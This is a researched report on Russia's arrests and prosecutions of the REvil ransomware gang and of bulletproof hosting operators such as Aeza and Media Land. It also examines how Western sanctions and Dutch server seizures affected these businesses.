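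But the marriage can't explain why the Russians left him free after the failed joint operation of 2010. He may already have had a protector or been useful to the FSB. Or he may have been an ordinary criminal who robbed foreigners, and acquired his connections later, when his wealth made him a useful contact.

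## REvil: the arrests of January 2022 and what followed

Yakubets and Kovalev appear to be free in Russia. But on 14 January 2022 the FSB detained 14 people it described as members of REvil, another large ransomware gang, and said publicly that the United States had asked it to act. Eight of them spent years in custody, though no Russian court tried them for ransomware.

### The gang and its two famous attacks

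REvil appeared in 2019, around the time that an older gang, GandCrab, closed, boasting that it had taken more than $2 billion from victims. Many researchers concluded that REvil was GandCrab reorganised under a new name. The spokesman for REvil's affiliate programme, who called himself Unknown, deposited $1 million with a Russian-language forum to show that he was serious, according to Krebs on Security (2026). The gang mostly chose victims with annual revenues above $100 million. IBM researchers cited by Krebs on Security (2022) estimated that it earned more than $120 million in 2020.

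REvil attacked JBS, the world's largest meat processor, about two weeks before Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin met in June 2021. JBS paid an $11 million ransom, as Miller and Tucker (2021) report in *Biden tells Putin Russia must crack down on cybercriminals*.

The second attack came on 2 July, just before an American holiday weekend, through software that Kaseya sold to IT firms for managing their customers' computers remotely. According to the indictment summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sodinokibi/REvil Ransomware Defendant Extradited to United States and Arraigned in Texas*, the attackers made this software install the ransomware of REvil, also known as Sodinokibi, on the computers it managed. One break-in therefore reached some 1,500 businesses, according to Dark Reading's *US Charges Ukrainian National for Kaseya Ransomware Attack* (2021).

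### What the two presidents agreed

Biden and Putin met in Geneva on 16 June 2021. Biden gave Putin a list of 16 sectors that he said must be off limits to attackers, according to the BBC's *Biden vows US action over Russian cyber-attacks*. The two presidents also set up a group of experts on ransomware under their national security councils. Oleg Khramov, deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, led the Russian side, and Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser, led the American one.

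The experts had met online four times by mid-July, as the Russian scholar Oleg Shakirov describes in *Mutual Warning*. The Americans mainly wanted Russia to act against ransomware gangs. The Russians wanted a broader agenda that included protecting military command systems from hackers.

Biden telephoned Putin on 9 July, a week after the Kaseya attack. Biden told reporters that he expected Russia to act against ransomware from its territory, even if the state had not sponsored it, provided the Americans supplied enough information about who was responsible. The Kremlin replied that American agencies had made no requests in the past month. An American official said there had been several, according to DW's *US-Russia ties* (2021).

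Both statements could be true. The Kremlin, in a summary carried in TASS's *Putin, Biden stress necessity of further contacts on cybersecurity*, called for cooperation through "bilateral legal mechanisms," so Moscow may have counted only formal requests under the mutual legal assistance treaty. An American who passed on a name at an experts' meeting might well have thought he had made a request.

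### REvil went offline before Russia arrested anyone

REvil's websites disappeared on 13 July, four days after the call, and so did Unknown. At the time, no one was sure exactly why (Morris, 2021). Moscow might have told the gang to stop, or its members might have decided to hide after attracting so much attention. SC Media's *REvil ransomware group was forced offline* later favoured the second explanation.

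The FBI had got into the gang's servers before the Kaseya attack. It also obtained a key that could unlock every Kaseya victim's files, but withheld it for weeks while it pursued the gang's members.

REvil returned on 11 September. A member called 0_neday had helped restore the websites from a backup, without realising that investigators already controlled some of the systems he was restarting. In October he wrote on a forum that the server was compromised and that he was leaving. Reuters described the operation against REvil in a report that Arab News published as *Governments turn tables on ransomware gang REvil by pushing it offline* (2021). Several countries took part, and one source said a foreign partner of the United States had done the hacking. Most of the sources were anonymous, but 0_neday's message supports their account.

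Polish police detained the Ukrainian affiliate Yaroslav Vasinskyi on 8 October. A month later American prosecutors announced that they had charged him with the Kaseya attack. They also charged a Russian, Yevgeniy Polyanin, and seized $6.1 million that they traced to ransoms he had allegedly received, but Polyanin remained in Russia.

By the end of 2021, REvil had lost its servers, its spokesman and several affiliates. DW's *US 'welcomes' Russian arrests of REvil ransomware gang* (2022) reports that security experts believed the gang had more or less dismantled itself before the FSB made the arrests.

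### The raids of 14 January 2022

The FSB said that it and the Interior Ministry had searched 25 addresses linked to 14 people in Moscow, St Petersburg, the regions around both cities, and Lipetsk. According to TASS's *Russia detains REvil ransomware hackers after notification from US*, officers seized:

- more than 426 million roubles, partly in cryptocurrency, then worth about $5.6 million;
- $600,000 and €500,000;
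- 20 luxury cars, along with computers and cryptocurrency wallets.

The FSB acknowledged the American request, saying that American agencies had told it about the gang's leader and his part in extorting money from foreign technology companies. It claimed to have identified every member of REvil and put an end to the gang, and it reported the results to the Americans. But according to Interfax's *FSB says it busted REvil cybergang at U.S. request*, the charge it announced was "unlawful circulation of means of payment." This offence, under Article 187 of the Russian criminal code, covers counterfeit bank cards and the like.

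The raids came 212 days after the Geneva meeting and 196 days after the Kaseya attack. Polish police had arrested Vasinskyi 98 days after the attack. Some observers thought the FSB could have acted months earlier, according to Nextgov's *Biden Official Credits Diplomacy With Russia for Arrest of Colonial Pipeline Hacker* (2022).

It is hard to tell how much of the delay was due to Russian reluctance. *Russia's Cyber Diplomacy*, a chapter from the PIR Center, a Moscow research institute, reports that formal legal assistance resumed in September 2021, after years in which the treaty had been practically frozen, and that missing evidence began to arrive from the United States only then. If that is right, Russian investigators took about four months to prepare raids on 14 people, which is not especially slow.

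### The confusion over Colonial Pipeline

The attackers who shut down Colonial Pipeline in May 2021 used the DarkSide ransomware, which belonged to a different gang from REvil, though news reports often attribute the attack to REvil. The pipeline supplies roughly half the fuel used on the American East Coast, and the company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million.

The confusion comes largely from the American government. On the day of the raids, a senior official speaking anonymously told reporters that one of the people arrested "was responsible for the attack against Colonial Pipeline last spring" (White House, *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official on Cybersecurity*, 2022).

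The official may still have been right, because the two gangs overlapped. Reuters' sources said that associates of REvil had developed DarkSide. When DarkSide closed in May 2021, its farewell message included passages that a leader of REvil had apparently written, as Krebs on Security (2021) noted. An affiliate could also have rented ransomware from both gangs. Axios' *U.S. confirms Russia arrested REvil ransomware hackers* (2022) also attributes the apparent mismatch to the loose membership of such gangs.

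The official did not name the man or describe the evidence, and Russian prosecutors did not charge anyone in the REvil case with the pipeline attack. We therefore have only one government's word that the FSB caught him.

### A ransomware case about payment cards

Of the 14 people in the FSB's announcement, only eight went on to face trial. What happened to the other six is unclear. One person involved with REvil told the pseudonymous blogger Dissent that the FSB had questioned him for about two hours and let him go (*Four members of REvil sentenced by Russian court*, 2024).

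The police finished their investigation in early 2023. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the eight faced 24 counts of making and selling counterfeit payment cards (translated in Dissent, 2023, *The FBI tried in vain*). Investigators also accused the alleged leader, Daniil Puzyrevsky, of a malware offence, because an expert had found a malicious program on a laptop. The case included just two thefts from people in the United States and did not cover the attacks on JBS or Kaseya. The file contained neither the victims' names nor the amount of damage.

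The FSB had already chosen the payment-card charge on the day of the raids, six weeks before the invasion of Ukraine, when the Americans were still praising its work. The end of cooperation between Russia and the United States after the invasion can therefore be only part of the reason for the charges. SecurityWeek's *Four REvil Ransomware Group Members Sentenced to Prison in Russia* gives the usual explanation, that without this cooperation Russian prosecutors could not prove the attacks on American companies.

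More likely, prosecutors used Article 187 because the charge was easier to prove. It required stolen card data on a suspect's computer, which Russian police could seize themselves, while proving the Kaseya attack would have required server logs and witnesses from abroad. Investigators may have used the card charge to keep the suspects in custody while they waited for American evidence, and been left with it when none came.

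Four of the men admitted to carding (using or selling stolen card data) between October 2015 and January 2022, according to Dissent (2025) in *Four REvil ransomware members released after time served on carding charges*. REvil did not exist for the first three and a half years of that period. The men may well have moved from carding to ransomware, as other criminals did, but the Russian courts never had to decide whether they belonged to REvil.

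### The sentences in Russia and the United States

The court sentenced the eight defendants in two groups. On 25 October 2024 the St Petersburg Garrison Military Court sentenced four men who had pleaded not guilty. Their lawyers argued that no American victim had filed a complaint in Russia. The other four pleaded guilty, and on 23 June 2025 a court sentenced them to five years each and released them at once for time already served in detention. It also confiscated luxury cars and hundreds of thousands of dollars in cash, according to CyberScoop's *Russian court releases several REvil ransomware gang members*.

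| Defendant | Convicted of | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Daniil Puzyrevsky | Payment-card and malware offences | 6 years |
| Ruslan Khansvyarov | Payment-card and malware offences | 5 years 6 months |
| Aleksey Malozemov | Payment-card offences | 5 years |
| Artem Zayets | Payment-card offences | 4 years 6 months |
| Andrey Bessonov, Mikhail Golovachuk, Roman Muromsky and Dmitry Korotayev | Payment-card and malware offences | 5 years each, released for time served |
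| Yaroslav Vasinskyi (United States) | Fraud, damage to computers and money laundering | 13 years 7 months |

The court may have released the four men under the normal rule for time served, rather than as a favour. They had spent less than three and a half years in detention on five-year sentences, but Russian law generally counts a day in pretrial detention as a day and a half in an ordinary penal colony, so their detention counted as slightly more than five years. If the same rule applied to Puzyrevsky, who got the longest sentence, he would have been due for release by about August 2026.

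Vasinskyi reached Dallas in March 2022 and pleaded guilty to 11 counts. A judge sentenced him in May 2024 and ordered him to pay more than $16 million to victims. He had taken part in more than 2,500 attacks with ransom demands totalling over $700 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sodinokibi/REvil Affiliate Sentenced for Role in $700M Ransomware Scheme*.

Vasinskyi's sentence was more than twice as long as Puzyrevsky's, mostly because of what the prosecutors chose to charge. An American court punished Vasinskyi for thousands of extortion attacks, while the Russian courts punished the eight for much smaller crimes. The Russian sentences of four and a half to six years were fairly severe for the payment-card charge, which carried at most seven.

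### The argument over who ended the cooperation

In April 2022 Khramov said that the White House had withdrawn from the talks and closed the communication channel. He said Russia had just proposed joint measures to protect both countries' critical infrastructure, according to TASS's *US unilaterally shuts down communication channel with Russia on cybersecurity*. A National Security Council spokesperson also told CyberScoop that the talks had stopped, but attributed this to the war, saying the group had not met since Russia began its "brutal war on Ukraine."

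Khramov therefore seems right about who closed the channel, but he leaves out the reason. The White House would have found it politically very difficult to keep discussing infrastructure security with Russia's Security Council during the invasion.

Moscow's second complaint was that Washington had sent too little evidence. In May 2022 Kommersant reported that the case had reached a dead end and that Russia would not charge the men over attacks on Americans. SC Media's *Russia nixes US charges against REvil defendants as cooperation fizzles* translates Kommersant's headline as "America doesn't care about Russian hackers." Shakirov writes that Russian investigators were already unhappy with the American material during the talks. Khramov suspected that the Americans mainly wanted to tell voters at home that they had made Russia act.

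This complaint is probably partly justified. American intelligence agencies had to agree on what to hand over, and the FBI would not have wanted to reveal everything it had learned inside REvil's servers. The suspected FSB leak to Roman Seleznev in 2009 had also given the Americans reason to be careful.

But the Russian accounts are hard to reconcile. According to the PIR Center, the evidence Russia received from the Americans in autumn 2021 allowed it to start cracking down on Evil Corp and TrickBot as well as REvil. If so, it is odd that the leaders of Evil Corp and TrickBot stayed free.

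Lack of evidence also doesn't explain Russia's treatment of Polyanin. The United States had published his name and the accusations against him two months before the raids. Yet Zero Day's *When Russia Helped the U.S. Nab Cybercriminals*, written before January 2022, says Russian authorities had apparently made no effort to arrest him. He was still on the American wanted list in June 2025.

In December 2025 Khramov said that cooperation could resume under the 1999 treaty on legal assistance if Washington wanted it, according to Interfax's *Russia-U.S. cybersecurity cooperation could resume with relevant resolve from Washington* (2025).

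### Why did Russia arrest them?

The American government presented the raids as a success for diplomacy. The official on the White House call credited the experts' group and the information it had shared, and said the arrests were not related to Ukraine. Russia's deputy foreign minister Oleg Syromolotov also called the action against REvil a concrete result of the talks, according to TASS. The two governments agreed on little else that winter, so their agreement is some evidence that the talks led to the raids, although both wanted to show that the talks had worked.

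Many outside experts thought Russia was using the arrests to send a message about Ukraine. Russia had about 100,000 troops near the Ukrainian border in January 2022, and Biden was threatening severe sanctions if it invaded. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, called the arrests "ransomware diplomacy." In his view, Moscow was offering to keep helping against ransomware if the United States held back on sanctions. Russia would have given up very little by making the offer, since REvil had already collapsed.

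These two explanations are compatible. American information could have made the arrests possible, and the Kremlin could have chosen a moment when they would be most useful. The timing supports Alperovitch, but it might also fit an ordinary investigation, since the raids came about four months after the evidence reportedly started to arrive. Nobody has produced a Russian document or witness to settle the matter.

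Events after the invasion are harder to explain if the arrests were only a signal. Russia invaded on 24 February, 41 days after the raids, and the sanctions came anyway. The men were no longer useful for bargaining, and one of their lawyers suggested that the security services could use their skills against Ukrainian hackers. Yet the courts kept extending their detention. Dissent, who had talked to members of REvil for years, could not understand why, because as far as she knew the gang had followed the rule against attacking targets in the former Soviet Union.

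Could the prosecutions have been a warning to other criminals in Russia? The FSB publicised the raids, and state media showed officers pushing suspects to the floor and piling up their cash. A hacker who watched this would have learned that sparing Russian victims did not guarantee his freedom. But a warning against ransomware would have been clearer if prosecutors had charged somebody with ransomware. The experts whom DW cites saw no sign of a wider crackdown at the time, and Russian gangs went on attacking foreign companies. (Russia did arrest other ransomware suspects later, mostly from 2024.)

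The long detention may also have continued because nobody senior had a reason to stop the prosecution. Once Russian investigators have opened a case and locked up the suspects, dropping it means admitting a mistake, and Russian courts acquit very few defendants. When one of the defence lawyers asked Khramov to help get the case dropped, the Security Council's staff answered that he would not interfere. This seems the best explanation for the years after the invasion, while diplomacy best explains the arrests themselves.

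The FSB's claim to have caught the whole gang looks doubtful. According to Shakirov, researchers saw REvil attacking again on a smaller scale in summer 2022. In spring 2026 German police named Daniil Shchukin, a 31-year-old Russian who was not among the eight defendants, as the head of both GandCrab and REvil. They accused him and others of at least 130 acts of sabotage and extortion in Germany.

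The German police believe Shchukin lives in Krasnodar, a region the FSB did not list among the places it raided. An image search by Krebs on Security matched the police photographs to pictures of a 2023 birthday party there, in which a young man called Daniel wore the same watch as the man in the police photographs. If that was Shchukin, he was free a year after the FSB said it had identified every member of his gang. The Americans may not have given the FSB his name by January 2022, but they put it in a public court filing in February 2023, and Russia has not announced his arrest.

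## Aeza and Media Land: two hosting companies under sanctions

After the REvil raids, Russian investigators brought cases against the people who run two hosting companies in St Petersburg, Aeza and Media Land. The United States and Britain sanctioned both companies in 2025 for serving ransomware gangs. As with REvil, the Russian cases concern other crimes. Much of the companies' infrastructure stayed online after the arrests.

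### The arrests at Aeza

On 1 April 2025 Russian investigators searched Aeza's office in St Petersburg, in the former headquarters of the mercenary company Wagner. About thirty Interior Ministry officers took part, according to *Disinformation, Malware and Drugs* (2025) by Qurium, a Swedish foundation that hosts and protects independent news sites. Qurium names six detainees, including Aeza's founders, Arseny Penzev and Yuri Bozoyan. A Moscow court put Bozoyan, the chief executive, and two employees in pretrial detention.

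The case grew out of an investigation into BlackSprut, a Russian-language drug market on Tor. According to Russian news reports, Aeza had provided servers for the market for two years and protected it from attacks that flood a site with traffic. The detentions came after an undercover police officer bought 4.19 grams of mephedrone, a stimulant.

Accounts of the charges differ. Qurium, citing the Russian press, lists creating a criminal community and illegal banking. The Insider's *Moscow court arrests CEO of Aeza Group* says that Bozoyan and the two employees were charged with taking part in a criminal group and attempting to sell drugs on a large scale. Both accounts may be partly right, because investigators can charge members of one group with different offences. Under Russian law, creating a criminal community carries 12 to 20 years in prison, while illegal banking by an organised group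 carries at most seven. Neither account mentions a charge for hosting ransomware or stealing foreigners' passwords.

Qurium's own data support the link to BlackSprut. They show 16 ordinary domain names that led visitors to the market, at 11 internet addresses connected with Aeza, the earliest in July 2023. The name of one address suggests it was Aeza's own traffic filter. Neighbouring addresses had hosted infostealers, programs that collect saved passwords from infected computers. This is good evidence that the market was an Aeza customer, but it doesn't show what Bozoyan or Penzev knew about the market.

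Researchers also link Aeza to Doppelgänger, a pro-Kremlin campaign that spreads disinformation through fake copies of European news sites. Even if someone in the Russian state valued any work Aeza did for the campaign, that didn't prevent the arrests.

Aeza said it would appoint a new director and that nothing else would change for customers of its Russian company. Igor Knyazev, the third owner, reportedly took over. On 10 April about a dozen of Aeza's several hundred address ranges went back to their original owner, a regional television company. Qurium saw no other major change in the network. No verdict in the case appears to have been reported.

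### The American sanctions of July 2025

The US Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft* (2025) announced sanctions on Aeza on 1 July, three months after the arrests. The Treasury accused Aeza of hosting the BianLian ransomware gang and several infostealers, and of helping hackers target American defence and technology companies. No court has tested these accusations.

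The sanctions covered Aeza Group, several affiliated companies and four men: Penzev, Bozoyan, Knyazev and the technical director, Vladimir Gast. Penzev, Bozoyan and Gast had been among those detained in Russia in April.

American suppliers had to stop dealing with everyone on the list. But the list identified its targets by name, and Aeza could change the names attached to its network. Within a day, some of its addresses were registered to a new holder, Smart Digital Ideas, according to Antipov (2026), in *Немецкий политик оказался владельцем сербской фирмы, помогавшей Aeza Group обходить санкции*. The Belgrade company officially sold computers and software wholesale. Some days later, one address range passed to Hypercore, a company registered in Britain. Recorded Future, whose researchers traced the transfers, had high confidence that Aeza was trying to keep control of addresses it might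 otherwise lose.

### How a network changes its name and keeps its machines

Suppose a criminal rents a server from a sanctioned host. The server is in a Frankfurt data centre and has the address 203.0.113.10. The registry's public database lists the host as the holder of the block of 256 addresses that includes this one. The host's autonomous system announces the block, a carrier passes the traffic on, and the data centre supplies space and electricity under a separate contract.

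The host transfers the block of IP addresses to a new company to escape the sanctions list, and the database then shows the new company's name. The new company publishes a record that allows a different autonomous system to announce the block. A technician changes a router's settings, and within minutes other networks send the block's traffic by the new route.

The server in Frankfurt is unchanged. It has the same address and files, so infected computers still find it, and the criminal may notice only a new company name on his invoice. A carrier that checks its customers against the sanctions list finds no match, because the new company isn't on it yet.

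Moving a customer to a new address is more disruptive. The host has to copy the virtual server's files to another machine and point the customer's domain name there, which briefly interrupts the service.

Qurium found that Aeza had changed names before, while keeping the same tax number. It was called Enotcloud for a few months in 2021, then Partner, and became Aeza Group in November 2022. Penzev and Bozoyan had earlier worked together at another hosting company, MskHost. One of Aeza's autonomous systems first belonged to people whom Qurium links to the sale of stolen passwords.

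These changes can be traced because monitoring projects keep public archives of which autonomous system announced each address block and when. Researchers used such archives to follow Aeza. A new name is therefore much more likely to get past an automatic check than to mislead an investigator.

The registry, RIPE NCC, could have stopped the transfers, but as a Dutch organisation it had little reason to act on American sanctions. It freezes the registrations of companies that the EU has sanctioned, and the EU had not sanctioned Aeza. Some time after November 2025, the investigative outlet VSquare reported that Aeza was still not on the EU's list and that the European Commission had declined to comment.

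EU sanctions can also come too late. Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* describes how Stark Industries, the host with many of the machines that Sophos counted, prepared for sanctions before the EU imposed them in May 2025. Its owners, two brothers, already had companies in Moldova, Russia and Britain. After news of the sanctions leaked, the brothers moved IP address blocks to other companies and soon continued the business under a new brand.

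### The sanctions of November 2025

On 19 November 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Aeza's new director, Maksim Makarov, along with Smart Digital Ideas and the Uzbek company Datavice. The Record's *US, allies sanction Russian bulletproof hosting services for ransomware support* reports that Britain and the United States both sanctioned Hypercore, which they called a front for Aeza. The British sanctions were important because the freeze applied in the country where Hypercore was registered.

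This was 141 days after the first American sanctions, while Aeza had needed about one day to change the first registrations. Governments take longer because they have to collect evidence that can survive a legal challenge, while a host only has to fill in a form to change a registration.

It can also be hard to tell who is behind a front company. A Balkan investigative network, whose findings Antipov summarises, reported that the owner and sole director of Smart Digital Ideas was a German citizen who had joined a town council in November 2025. The owner did not answer the reporters' questions. Owning the company doesn't prove that he ran its network or knew what the addresses were for.

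### Who kept Aeza connected?

In October 2026 Qurium published *Sanctioned, Still Connected*, a study of what had happened to Aeza's network. Aeza's main network had about 6,400 addresses at the end of 2022. By September 2026 Aeza International (its British company) and a related provider, NetCrafters, together used more than 137,000, according to Antipov's *Семь бед — один ребрендинг* (2026), a summary of the study. Qurium identified 11 legal entities that held more than two thirds of the addresses.

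The addresses were in 536 ranges, averaging about 256 addresses each. A block of 256 is the smallest that other networks normally accept, so Aeza seems to have built its network from hundreds of these blocks. Such a network is easy to transfer a few blocks at a time, and losing any one supplier of addresses does little harm.

Much of this growth may have come before the sanctions, since Aeza already had several hundred ranges in April 2025. Many of the addresses may also serve ordinary customers, and Qurium did not find that cyberattacks had increased. Its more important finding is that carriers kept serving the network after the addresses passed to other companies. Aeza International, which the United States had sanctioned, was also still using addresses under its own name.

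Recorded Future's *Malicious Infrastructure Finds Stability with aurologic GmbH* reports that one of the carriers, the German company aurologic, continued to connect Aeza International to the internet after the American sanctions. Aurologic's chief executive, Joseph Hofmann, defended his position on public forums. American sanctions do not directly bind a German company that deals with a British one such as Aeza International, but the German company risks trouble with American banks and suppliers. As long as the EU did not list Aeza, aurologic could keep it as a customer without breaking EU sanctions.

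After Qurium and the German newsroom CORRECTIV exposed the hosts behind Doppelgänger in 2024, several other carriers voluntarily disconnected them, Qurium reports. But Aeza's customers could still reach the internet as long as some carriers kept Aeza connected.

Much of this infrastructure was within reach of European police. Qurium found that Doppelgänger, which used Aeza's international business as its hub, ran from European data centres, and that data centres in Germany held a large part of its content.

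### Volosovik's career as Yalishanda

Media Land's owner, Aleksandr Volosovik, has been renting servers to criminals for much longer. He called himself Yalishanda, the Chinese form of Alexander. Intel 471's *Actor yalishanda* (2023) says he had been prominent in the business for a decade and ran one of the most popular services in the world.

Krebs on Security (2019) identified him from his application to ChronoPay, a Russian payment company. He had attached business records for his companies in China and a scan of his Russian passport, which the embassy in Beijing had issued. The passport gave his birthplace as Ukraine. He had lived in Beijing, then in Vladivostok, and moved to St Petersburg around the beginning of 2018. Intel 471 says it had known his name since 2017.

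His customers changed as different kinds of cybercrime became popular. Intel 471 connects his servers to Evil Corp's Dridex program and to ransomware campaigns. The National Crime Agency lists LockBit, Evil Corp and Black Basta among his customers. According to Cybersecurity Help's *One of largest bulletproof web hosting providers Media Land*, somebody leaked Media Land's internal files in 2025, including details of past customers and what they had rented. Some of the files were from as recently as February of that year.

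None of this seems to have caused him trouble in Russia before 2026, even though Media Land was a registered Russian company, he was its director, and his name and city had been public in English since 2019.

The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Media Land on 19 November 2025, the same day as the second round of sanctions against Aeza. The US Treasury alleged that Volosovik's colleague Kirill Zatolokin collected payments and dealt with criminal customers, and that Yulia Pankova managed the finances. It also sanctioned a subsidiary called Data Center Kirishi. Kirishi is a town in the region around St Petersburg, so Media Land probably has its own data centre there, which would be much harder for foreigners to reach than a rented server in Germany.

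### What American prosecutors say about Media Land

A grand jury in Ohio had indicted all three in December 2024, along with Media Land and its sister company ML.Cloud. The court unsealed the indictment on 14 July 2026. The charges are:

- conspiracy to commit computer fraud and to aid and abet it;
- wire fraud and conspiracy to commit it;
- conspiracy to launder money.

The US Department of Justice's *Three Russian Nationals and Two Companies Indicted for International Cybercrimes* says that criminals using the two indicted companies' services targeted 42 victims, including banks, schools and hospitals, in 21 American states. It puts the losses at more than $62 million. That averages about $1.5 million per victim, though a few large cases may account for most of the total. The figure covers only the victims in the indictment, so it is a poor guide to the damage Media Land's customers did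 worldwide.

Renting out servers is legal, so prosecutors need to show that Volosovik knew what his customers were doing, though not that he attacked anyone himself. According to the indictment, he advertised on criminal forums and promoted features useful to criminals. If prosecutors can prove that he wrote those advertisements, it will be hard for him to claim that he ran an ordinary hosting business.

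These are all still allegations. The defendants are presumed innocent, and none has appeared before an American court. The leaked files could support the charges, but the grand jury indicted the defendants before the most recent files were created, so it must have had other evidence.

Some of that evidence may have come from the servers. Media Land's infrastructure also operated from China, Finland, the Netherlands and the United States, according to the indictment. American agents could search a server in the United States with a warrant, and the Dutch police and prosecutors helped with the case. The Justice Department did not announce that anyone had seized the servers. Investigators may have left them running to watch who used them, as they sometimes do, or the machines may have belonged to legitimate companies that rented them to Media Land.

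The indictment stayed sealed for 19 months. By July 2026 Volosovik was unlikely to be caught abroad, because the sanctions had warned him and a Russian court had restricted his movements.

The United States also offered a reward of up to $10 million for information. Kommersant's *США обвинили трех петербуржцев в киберпреступлениях с ущербом более $62 млн* says the reward is for information on the defendants' whereabouts and accomplices. The American announcement limits it to information on associates with links to a foreign government and on a government's use of the two companies. Officials evidently suspect such links, but they did not allege any in the charges they announced.

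Kommersant quotes no Russian official and none of the defendants. No official Russian response to the indictment appears to have been reported.

### The house arrest in Moscow

In late April 2026, a customer complained on Exploit, a criminal forum, that Volosovik's service had been down for several days. The forum then banned Volosovik. Intel 471 looked into his disappearance and found a Russian court record, dated 30 April, of an appeal against his house arrest order. The case concerned the illegal circulation of payment instruments and related financial fraud. The main offence appears to be the same one the FSB announced after the REvil raids.

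Only Intel 471 seems to have reported this record, so it warrants some caution. The record explains why a man who had kept his business going for more than a decade suddenly stopped answering his customers. It is unknown whose money the alleged fraud involved, or whether the American sanctions were connected to the case.

Russia eventually charged both Aeza's chief and Volosovik, so its treatment of the two hosts differed less than it seemed to in 2025, when only Aeza's chief was in jail. Volosovik got the milder restriction, but this may be because his charge was less serious than running a criminal community. The timing of the cases is part of a wider argument about Russian arrests since 2024.

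In both cases the investigators targeted people, and much of the infrastructure stayed online. Volosovik's main product was a fast-flux service, which used constantly changing relay machines that he rented from 19 hosting companies, including the Russian company Sprinthost. Of the 2,240 customer domains Intel 471 was tracking in April 2026, 1,439 were still active in June, and 1,156 of those still led to his known machines.

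Intel 471 describes this as about 80 percent of domains remaining operational, but that is a share of the domains still active in June. The same operational domains make up only 52 percent of the April list. However, criminals discard domains all the time, so some of the missing ones would have gone anyway, and there is no figure for an ordinary two-month period for comparison.

Someone may have been running the service for Volosovik while he was under house arrest. Intel 471 also suggests that customers may have kept using what he had already set up. The second explanation becomes less plausible as time passes, because the relays were rented from 19 companies, at least some of which would cut off a customer who stopped paying.

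### What the Dutch police did to Zservers

The case of Zservers, a smaller Russian host based in Barnaul, Siberia, went differently because some of its machines were in Amsterdam. The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned it in February 2025 for supplying LockBit. According to the US Treasury, Canadian police searched the home of a LockBit affiliate in 2022 and found a laptop connected to an IP address that Zservers had leased.

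That same week, the Amsterdam police took 127 of its servers offline in a data centre in the city, after an investigation of more than a year. They said they had found LockBit and Conti hacking tools on the servers.

Seizing the computers achieved several things that sanctions cannot. The host can't get them back by changing its company name. Its customers lose whatever they hadn't copied elsewhere, including stolen files and the command servers for attacks in progress. The police also get the disks, which may contain customer records and lead to other suspects. The police needed a Dutch legal basis for entering a building in Amsterdam, but no help from the Russian authorities.

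The Dutch police did something similar in November 2025, when they seized about 250 physical servers in The Hague and Zoetermeer, taking thousands of virtual servers offline. TechRadar's *Another bulletproof hosting service has been locked down by global law forces* identifies the host as CrazyRDP.

Seizures have limits too. The Zservers administrators named by the US Treasury were Russians, and the operation in Amsterdam did not lead to their arrest. They could rent new machines, perhaps in Russia this time. The police also have to find the right machines, which is harder if a host spreads its customers over 19 companies, as Volosovik did. An operation against 127 servers can take a specialised team a year, so the police cannot do this to every host.

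Still, the Zservers case suggests that a Russian host takes a real risk when it keeps machines in the Netherlands. A host that moved everything to Russia would be safer from foreign police but easier for foreign networks to block.

### Did the sanctions reduce ransomware?

When Britain sanctioned Media Land, Paul Foster of the National Crime Agency said the sanctions would make it harder for criminals to plan and profit from their schemes. No published study appears to have measured whether they did.

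Total ransom payments cannot settle the question. Chainalysis estimates that they fell by roughly 30 percent between 2023 and 2024, before the United States had sanctioned any of the three hosts. In that period, police disrupted LockBit and more victims refused to pay. If payments fell again after the sanctions, it would be very difficult to say how much losing a host had contributed.

Server counts have a similar problem. The security company Hunt.io found 1,252 command servers at 165 Russian providers in the first three months of 2026, according to VPN Central's *1,250+ C2 servers mapped across Russian hosting providers in new Hunt.io analysis*. The business in Russia was therefore still large after a year of sanctions, but without a comparable count from early 2025, we can't tell whether it was growing or shrinking. Silent Push, which sells information about bulletproof hosting, says the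 business is expanding, but gives no sign of having tested what would have happened without sanctions.

A better test would compare gangs that rented from a sanctioned host with similar gangs that rented elsewhere, and count their attacks before and after the sanctions. The leaked Media Land files might make this possible for some customers, though most of the records predate the sanctions.

In August 2026 Intel 471 described a shift in the hosting market from a few veteran operators to many smaller ones. Besides Volosovik, the leading operators had been Mykhaylo Rytikov, who had hosted Bogachev among others, and someone known as ccweb. In the summer of 2025 ccweb seems to have stopped selling publicly and begun to work privately. Sanctions on other hosts may have prompted this, but Intel 471 couldn't confirm it. Former resellers and new brands took on some of the displaced customers.

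Sanctions were only one of the causes. Intel 471 lists them together with arrests and seizures, and Volosovik's customers left after he vanished in April 2026, five months after the sanctions. Some had lost confidence in him even though their sites still worked. His main asset was a reputation for never going down, so the proceedings in a Moscow court probably hurt his business more than the US Treasury's sanctions did.

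A fragmented market helps criminals because no single arrest or seizure affects as many of them as the loss of McColo did in 2008. But Intel 471 expects the newcomers to be worse at hiding their machines and identities, at least for a while, and a criminal choosing among unfamiliar brands can't easily tell a reliable host from a swindler or a police informant.

Some customers gave up on bulletproof hosts. Of the domains that left Volosovik's network, 84 moved to Cloudflare, an American company that relays traffic for many legitimate websites. When American agencies published advice on bulletproof hosting in November 2025, CISA said it aimed to push criminals towards providers that answer complaints and police requests. The 84 domains are a small success by that standard, because an American court can order Cloudflare to hand over its records on them.

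## Arrests inside Russia since 2024 and rival explanations of the pattern

The cases against Aeza and Volosovik were part of a longer run of arrests. Since early 2024, Russian investigators have also detained cryptocurrency launderers, a ransomware affiliate wanted by the FBI, the alleged makers of a password-stealing program and a founder of Russia's biggest online drug market. Some of these people had apparently harmed only foreigners, so the rule against attacking Russians can't explain all the arrests.

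### Cryptex and UAPS

On 2 October 2024 the Investigative Committee, the federal agency for serious crimes, announced a case against the creators of Cryptex, a cryptocurrency exchange, and UAPS, an anonymous payment system. Cryptex let customers register without proving who they were, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Opens Criminal Case Against Cryptex, UAPS Payment System Creators* (2024). Officers carried out 148 searches in 14 regions and took 96 people to Moscow, RTVI's *СК завел дело на создателей криптобиржи Cryptex, задержаны около 100 человек* reports. The Committee said the group had formed in 2013, built 33 other online services and mainly served hackers who wanted to launder money. It put turnover for 2023 at more than 112 billion roubles and the group's income at 3.7 billion, about 3 percent of turnover, which looks like an exchange's commission.

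The charges were running or joining a criminal community, illegal access to computer data, illegal banking, and unlawful circulation of means of payment. The last of these charges was also used against REvil. None of the charges was for money laundering, although the Committee said most customers came for that.

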